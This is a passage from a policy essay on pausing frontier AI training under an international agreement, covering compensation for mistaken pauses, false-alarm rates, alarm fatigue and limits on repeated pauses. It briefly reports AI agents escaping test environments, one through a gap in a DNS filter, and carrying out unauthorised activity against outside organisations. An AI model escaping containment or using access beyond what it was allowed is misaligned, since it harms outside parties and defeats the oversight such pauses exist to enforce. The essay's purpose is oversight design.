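A capped payment would cover idle chips at a standard hourly rate, minus whatever the chips earned from other work. The agreement would set the rate in advance and update it from market prices, to avoid the British mistake with livestock. In the example, the developer would get $16.8 million if it recovered three-quarters of the value through other work and $67.2 million if it recovered nothing. To give the developer a reason to find other work for the chips, the fund could calculate the payment as if the developer had recovered at least half. Lost sales would not count, because nobody can measure them reliably.

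Developers could pay for mistaken pauses themselves through a common fund. Suppose six developers have comparable runs, the panel pauses each of them once every two years, and two-thirds of the pauses are false alarms. The fund would cover two mistaken pauses a year, or $134 million at the full chip cost, so each developer would contribute about $22 million a year. That is about 0.12% of Anthropic's computing bill at its early 2026 rate of spending. Developers that repeatedly cause alarms through negligence could contribute more.

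Australia shares the cost of livestock epidemics in a similar way. Governments pay the whole cost of responding to diseases that mainly threaten the public, and industry pays up to 80% when the main threat is to farm profits. On that principle governments should contribute to an AI fund too, since the public benefits from the precaution. But the developers created the risk and can afford the levy, so they should pay for most of the fund.

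Paying only developers that cooperate is the best of the four ideas, and it can be combined with a cap on payments and a common fund. A developer would qualify if it reported the warning sign itself or supplied everything on the agreed data list on time. But a panel that wanted to save money could call a developer uncooperative for challenging the halt. The agreement should state that a legal challenge doesn't count against the developer, and an independent referee should decide disputes over what the developer supplied.

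Extra computing allowance could replace money as compensation only if the agreement also limited how much computing power each developer may use for training. Pausing 100,000 chips for two weeks loses 33.6 million chip-hours. Returning those hours over the following six months would let the developer use about 7,700 chips above its usual limit. This comes closer than cash to restoring a lost lead, provided the developer can find the extra chips. It could also encourage a rushed run just after a safety alarm, so the allowance should be spread out and available only after the assessors have cleared the model.

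### Who pays under a treaty

The simplest arrangement is for each government to compensate its own developers. No money would cross a border, and governments could use existing budgets and courts. But a government that dislikes the panel's decision would have an incentive to publicly blame the panel for the cost, and poorer countries would be less able to protect their companies. Rich countries could also pay so generously that a pause hardly affected their developers, making the burden unequal.

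Governments could instead pay into one international fund. The EU did something similar when its common budget compensated the cucumber growers for losses that followed one German city's mistake. The United States and China have no such budget, and Congress seems unlikely to vote to compensate a Chinese developer. A levy on developers would avoid part of this problem, because the money would come from the companies that might later claim it. Developers would need to pay in before any alarm, since a government angry about a halt might tell its companies to stop contributing.

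The fund should cover ordinary false alarms, where the panel acted properly and the run turned out not to meet the danger condition. If a tribunal finds that the panel acted on inadequate evidence or caused a loss by breaking its procedure, the treaty organisation should pay from its members' contributions, and could pay more than the standard rate. It would be unfair to charge developers for the panel's misconduct, which they would have no way to correct.

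A state that knowingly raised a false alarm should pay for it. Under a milder rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council considers whether a country that abused the inspection procedure should bear some of the cost. An AI agreement could require a deposit from the accusing state, perhaps equal to two weeks of the run's chip costs, to be returned unless the tribunal found bad faith. Returning the deposit after an honest mistake is essential because smaller countries, which may be the first to notice an escaped model on their networks, could not otherwise afford to report it.

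## False alarms and limits on repeated pauses

The compensation fund suggested earlier would cover mistaken pauses, which could easily be the majority. A panel can choose a sensible trigger, follow its own rules and still pause mostly safe runs, because it checks far more safe runs than dangerous ones.

Suppose an agreement covers ten training runs and inspectors check each run ten times a year. Of these 100 checks, 2% concern a real danger. The test catches 90% of dangers and wrongly flags 10% of safe cases. In a year the inspectors can expect

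true alarms: 100 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8

false alarms: 100 × 0.98 × 0.1 = 9.8

Only 1.8 of the 11.6 alarms, or about 16%, are true. If every alarm leads to a four-week pause, the average run loses nearly four weeks a year to false alarms.

The trigger may still be worth using. With the earlier illustrative values, a panel should pause a run, rather than test it while it trains, once the chance of danger exceeds 15.1%. An alarm in this example raises that chance from 2% to 15.5%, so a pause is narrowly justified even though about five in six alarms are false.

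Automatic warnings in other fields have the same problem. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, note that often only a small proportion of a detector's warnings are true, even if it is very sensitive and has a strict threshold. For half the alarms in the example to be true, the test could wrongly flag no more than 1.8% of safe cases. If danger were rarer, with only one check in 500 concerning a real danger, fewer than 2% of the original test's alarms would be true.

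People tend to give too little weight to false alarms. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) measured how much volunteers would pay for warnings of differing accuracy about an event whose probability they knew. When the event was unlikely, the volunteers did not lower their offers enough as false alarms became more costly. Treaty negotiators could make the same mistake if they compare tests mainly by how many dangers each one catches.

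### A second test before pausing

The panel could pause a run only if a second test also raises an alarm. The table assumes that both tests are equally accurate.

| Rule for pausing | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true | Dangers missed a year | Weeks each run loses to false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.8 | 9.8 | 16% | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| Two independent tests | 1.6 | 1.0 | 62% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
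| Two tests, with half the false alarms due to a shared fault | 1.6 | 5.4 | 23% | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Two tests that always agree | 1.8 | 9.8 | 16% | 0.2 | 3.9 |

An independent second test removes 90% of the false alarms, so the average run loses about three days a year instead of four weeks. But the panel then misses 19% of dangers instead of 10%.

A fault shared by both tests removes much of this benefit. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the two hacking benchmarks discussed earlier, might share one. Assessors can check for this by running both tests on old models that they have good reason to think harmless. In 1,000 such checks, the two tests would raise an alarm together about 10 times if they were independent, and about 55 times if half the false alarms came from a shared fault.

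A second test also takes time, and a dangerous model could do harm while the panel waits. If the test takes three days, the panel could pause the run for those three days and extend the pause to four weeks only if the second test raises an alarm too. Each run would then lose about five days a year to false alarms.

### Evidence on alarm fatigue

False alarms may also make people respond less to later alarms, an effect called alarm fatigue. Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, studied this in a laboratory by threatening volunteers with painful electric shocks and then cancelling the shocks. Each false alarm made the warnings seem less trustworthy, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*.

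In one experiment, Breznitz gave volunteers three warnings before a shock was due and three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. People may therefore decide whether to believe an alarm before they have heard all the evidence.

In other laboratory experiments, most participants ignored many of the alarms when half or fewer were true. They ignored far fewer if they could check whether an alarm was true.

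About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter used tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 to compare parts of the country with different shares of false warnings. They estimated that, other things being equal, areas where that share was one standard deviation higher had 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. However, they did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

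Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to observing this. They asked people what they had done in response to a tornado warning within the past month. Their results imply that where a county's share of false warnings was ten percentage points higher, residents' odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower. They urged significant caution about this result, and noted that most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no such effect.

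About 65% of the respondents thought false alarms were very rare in their area, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. It is hard to see how people could lose trust because of false alarms they hadn't noticed.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, then found in four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States that the true share of false warnings in a respondent's county did not predict whether they had acted on a warning. Respondents estimated this share at 39% on average, but the true average was about 87%. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that when the true share was ten percentage points higher, the odds of acting were between 6% lower and 15% higher. The surveys were therefore large enough to detect the 18% fall estimated earlier, and they contradict that estimate.

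The two groups of researchers asked different people in different years, and Lim and colleagues relied on what a paid online panel remembered about past tornadoes. Lim and colleagues also found that people who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to report taking action, which is hard to explain. False alarms probably weaken people's response in some places, but nobody can reliably say by how much.

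Why false alarms happen may matter as much as how many there are. In July 2020, workers accidentally set off a siren in Carnation, a small American town below a dam, and a recorded voice told residents that the dam had failed. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else was coming. False tornado warnings, by contrast, usually follow a real storm, and many people regard them as reasonable.

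Mackie (2023) concludes in a short briefing note, *False Alarms and Near Misses*, that people who understand why an alarm was false usually respond just as well to the next one. An AI panel should therefore publish the cause of each false alarm, as far as secrecy allows. The panel may have less control over other people's warnings. Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* reports that Mackie's earlier research in fire-prone areas found warning fatigue was highest at the start of the fire season, after months of unofficial warnings such as media reports. Repeated public predictions of AI disaster could tire people in the same way before a panel announces anything.

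### Staff who read alerts

Most of this research concerns people who are free to ignore a warning. Developers under a binding halt don't have that choice, so their compliance depends less on public trust, although governments that lose patience could leave the agreement. Alarm fatigue is a more immediate danger among the engineers and inspectors who read alerts every day and decide which ones to pass on.

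Hospital staff also face frequent false alarms. Over 31 days in 2013, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from monitors at 77 intensive-care beds. Many were silent, but nurses still heard about 187 per bed each day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

Frequent unnecessary alarms do appear to slow staff down. Another team filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they took longer to respond when there had been more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. Some of that delay may have been sensible, since a nurse who can see that a patient is well doesn't need to hurry, but the same habit is dangerous when an alarm is real.

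Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks, and OpenAI misread alerts about agents that had reached outside services. Neither company has shown that fatigue caused these mistakes. Still, an agreement should require developers to record how many alerts each reviewer handles, and inspectors could slip in known dangerous cases to see how many the reviewers catch.

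### The 2009 influenza pandemic

Authorities can become unwilling to raise alarms even if people would still respond to them. WHO's experience with influenza is the best-known example. In June 2009 it declared an H1N1 pandemic, which turned out much milder than many people had feared. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, although researchers later estimated that the virus killed about 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year.

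Governments spent heavily on the response, and the declaration triggered some of their vaccine contracts. France ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, accused WHO and governments of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear.

Critics also suspected that drug companies had influenced the decision. WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, and some experts who helped write its earlier pandemic guidance had received money from companies that made influenza drugs. Shortly before the declaration, WHO had also removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses. WHO replied that its formal criteria had always been based on how far a virus had spread, not how severe it was.

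A review committee reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decision to declare a pandemic, but it criticised WHO for secrecy and for lacking a consistent way to measure severity. The alarm was correct by WHO's own criteria, because the virus had spread around the world, but it was false to anyone who thought "pandemic" meant an exceptionally deadly disease. An AI panel could face the same dispute if it called a model "dangerous" without saying what the model could do and how much harm might follow.

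Five years later WHO was slow to act on Ebola. It declared an emergency on 8 August 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak. Some observers thought the criticism over influenza had made officials hesitant. Officials also worried about angering the affected governments and harming their economies, so the criticism was at most part of the reason.

Weather forecasters face similar pressure. After 2012, American forecasters tried harder to avoid false tornado warnings, and the share of warnings that were false fell. Lim and colleagues note that the share of tornadoes detected in advance also fell. Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that casualties do not fall when forecasters miss more tornadoes to avoid false warnings, or issue more false warnings to avoid missing tornadoes.

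A panel can also lose credibility by missing a danger. Nautilus describes an online experiment, published in 2023, in which participants spent points on protection over ten simulated seasons. Participants whose forecasts often gave false alarms bought less protection than those with more accurate forecasts, while those whose forecasts often missed bad seasons bought more, because they had stopped believing forecasts of safety. After one serious miss, governments might likewise disbelieve an AI panel that cleared a run, and would then vote to keep harmless runs stopped.

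Explaining what caused a false alarm helps keep people's trust, but it is less help to an official who expects to be blamed for the next one. The agreement could protect officials by publishing in advance what share of alarms is expected to be false. If governments have already accepted that five out of six first alarms will be false, they will find it harder to treat a false alarm as a scandal.

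### Limits on serial pauses

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it expected to pause training again. It had just paused for the second time in three months, Boston 25 News reported. Neither halt was a false alarm, because OpenAI's agents had got out of their test environments. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described pausing as one way the company controls its pace. The company now requires a safety review before each model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Adding reviews will produce more false alarms as well as catch more dangers.

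The flaws OpenAI found before restarting training affected almost every service that still linked its training systems to the outside world, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. If each flaw or incident counted as a separate trigger, training might never resume. A panel should therefore address all alarms with the same cause in a single halt.

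A developer could face several unrelated pauses in a year and lose much of its lead. It can reasonably want a limit on pauses, but any limit also gives a dangerous run some protection from being paused.

A yearly cap could limit each run to 56 days of provisional halts, enough for two four-week pauses. At the error rates in the example, about a quarter of runs would have at least two false alarms in a year and use up their allowance. A developer could also use it up deliberately by setting off harmless alarms before a risky stage of training. If the allowance ran out at the end of March, a dangerous run with a 5% chance of causing harm in any four weeks would have about a 39% chance of causing it before the year ended.

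A cap on repeated pauses can let a dangerous run continue, and an override for strong evidence does little to fix this. If assessors can already demonstrate the danger, they can confirm a halt without a provisional one. The override doesn't help when the evidence is still weak, which is the situation provisional halts are meant for. It would be better to let the panel keep some less disruptive powers after the cap is reached, such as a three-day stop for a second test or a ban on outside tools.

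**New evidence.** The agreement could forbid a second pause based on the same evidence as the first. English law has a similar rule for suspects released without charge because the time limit on detention has run out. The police can't arrest them again for the same offence without a warrant unless new evidence has come to light or officers have analysed the existing evidence in a way they could not reasonably have done before.

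A treaty should allow new analysis as grounds for another pause as well, but without the word "reasonably". Anthropic found its fourth incident in transcripts that an earlier search had missed, and a developer could argue that a competent search would have found it the first time. That criticism of the search is fair, but it doesn't justify letting a dangerous run continue.

Repeating tests also makes it easy to produce new evidence. A safe run that takes ten independent tests, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm, has a 65% chance of failing at least one. The panel should therefore consider every test the run has taken, including those it passed. The limit on repeated pauses hardly needs an override, since strong evidence of danger will nearly always be new.

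A third pause should require more evidence than the first only if the assessments that cleared the run twice were reliable enough to make it look safer than it did before the alarms. In the example, an alarm raises the chance of danger from 2% to about 16%. If an assessment that is right 90% of the time then clears the run, the chance falls back to 2%, so the next alarm deserves as much weight as the last one.

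If an assessment that is right 99% of the time finds no danger, the chance that the danger is real falls to about 0.2%, and another alarm raises it to only 1.6%. It then makes sense to require stronger evidence for another pause, but only while the model remains much the same. A standard that rose all year would be strictest near the end of training, when the model was probably most capable. An override for strong evidence would not help, because strong evidence would meet the higher standard anyway and weak evidence would still fail. A safer rule would require two independent tests for another pause over the same danger within, say, three months. After that, the ordinary standard would apply again.

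The agreement could set a fixed rest period after each pause, during which no new pause could begin, so that the developer could plan its work. The developer would also know exactly when nobody could stop it. OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on 28 August 2026, and an agent escaped through the gap in its DNS filter 23 days later. A 30-day rest period covering all of OpenAI's training would have prevented a provisional halt at that point.

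An override works better with a rest period than with a cap. The September escape left clear records, so a panel could have quickly shown that it was real. Ambiguous evidence would have to wait, but for at most 30 days, and a dangerous run has only about a 5% chance of causing harm in that time. The rest period would do even less damage if it barred only pauses based on the test that had just given a false alarm.

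### Flags raised in bad faith

A rival government or company might raise alarms just to slow a competitor. Makers of brand-name drugs have used a similar tactic, filing petitions with the FDA, which anyone can do, to delay cheaper copies. The US Federal Trade Commission accused one company, ViroPharma, of making 43 submissions to the FDA and bringing three lawsuits to delay copies of its antibiotic Vancocin. The FDA rejected the company's arguments in 2012 and approved the copies. The commission did not sue until 2017, and the courts dismissed its case because the alleged misconduct had ended years earlier.

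In 2007 Congress barred the FDA from delaying approval of a generic drug because of a petition, unless the agency decides that the delay is necessary to protect public health. An AI agreement could adopt the same principle, which doesn't depend on punishing anyone. A flag from a rival would start an inquiry, but a training run would stop only if the panel made its own preliminary finding. This would remove most of the benefit of a false flag, although a large number of them could still take up the panel staff's time.

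Penalties for false alarms are harder to design because most honest alarms will also turn out to be wrong. If 84% of honest alarms are false, a state acting in good faith has about a 19% chance of raising ten false alarms in a row. That chance drops below 5% only at 18 in a row. A tribunal should therefore punish a state only for misconduct, such as inventing evidence or hiding results that would have cleared the training run.

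Financial penalties alone may not deter a rich state that wants to catch up, so the tribunal might also suspend its right to raise flags. But that state could be the first to find an escaped model on its networks, so the panel should still read its reports and require support from another source before acting on them. An override works well here if the state can hand over a copy of the model or the logs of an attack, because assessors can examine these without trusting the sender.

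### Limits on the test

All these limits give a run more protection after a false alarm, but the fault often lies in the test. An agreement could instead give the technical body 30 days to repair a test, or stop using it as a trigger, if it caused three false alarms in a year for the same reason. Meanwhile, the panel could still pause any run on other evidence.

A stricter threshold might reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose it halved the share of safe cases wrongly flagged, from 10% to 5%, but also lowered the share of dangers caught from 90% to 80%. The ten runs would then have 1.6 true alarms and 4.9 false ones a year, so about a quarter of alarms would be true. The panel would have to decide whether fewer interruptions were worth missing one danger in five instead of one in ten.

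Developers could abuse this rule as well, by setting off false alarms until the technical body withdrew a test they expected to fail later. To prevent this, the rule should require the three false alarms to come from runs by at least two developers in different countries.
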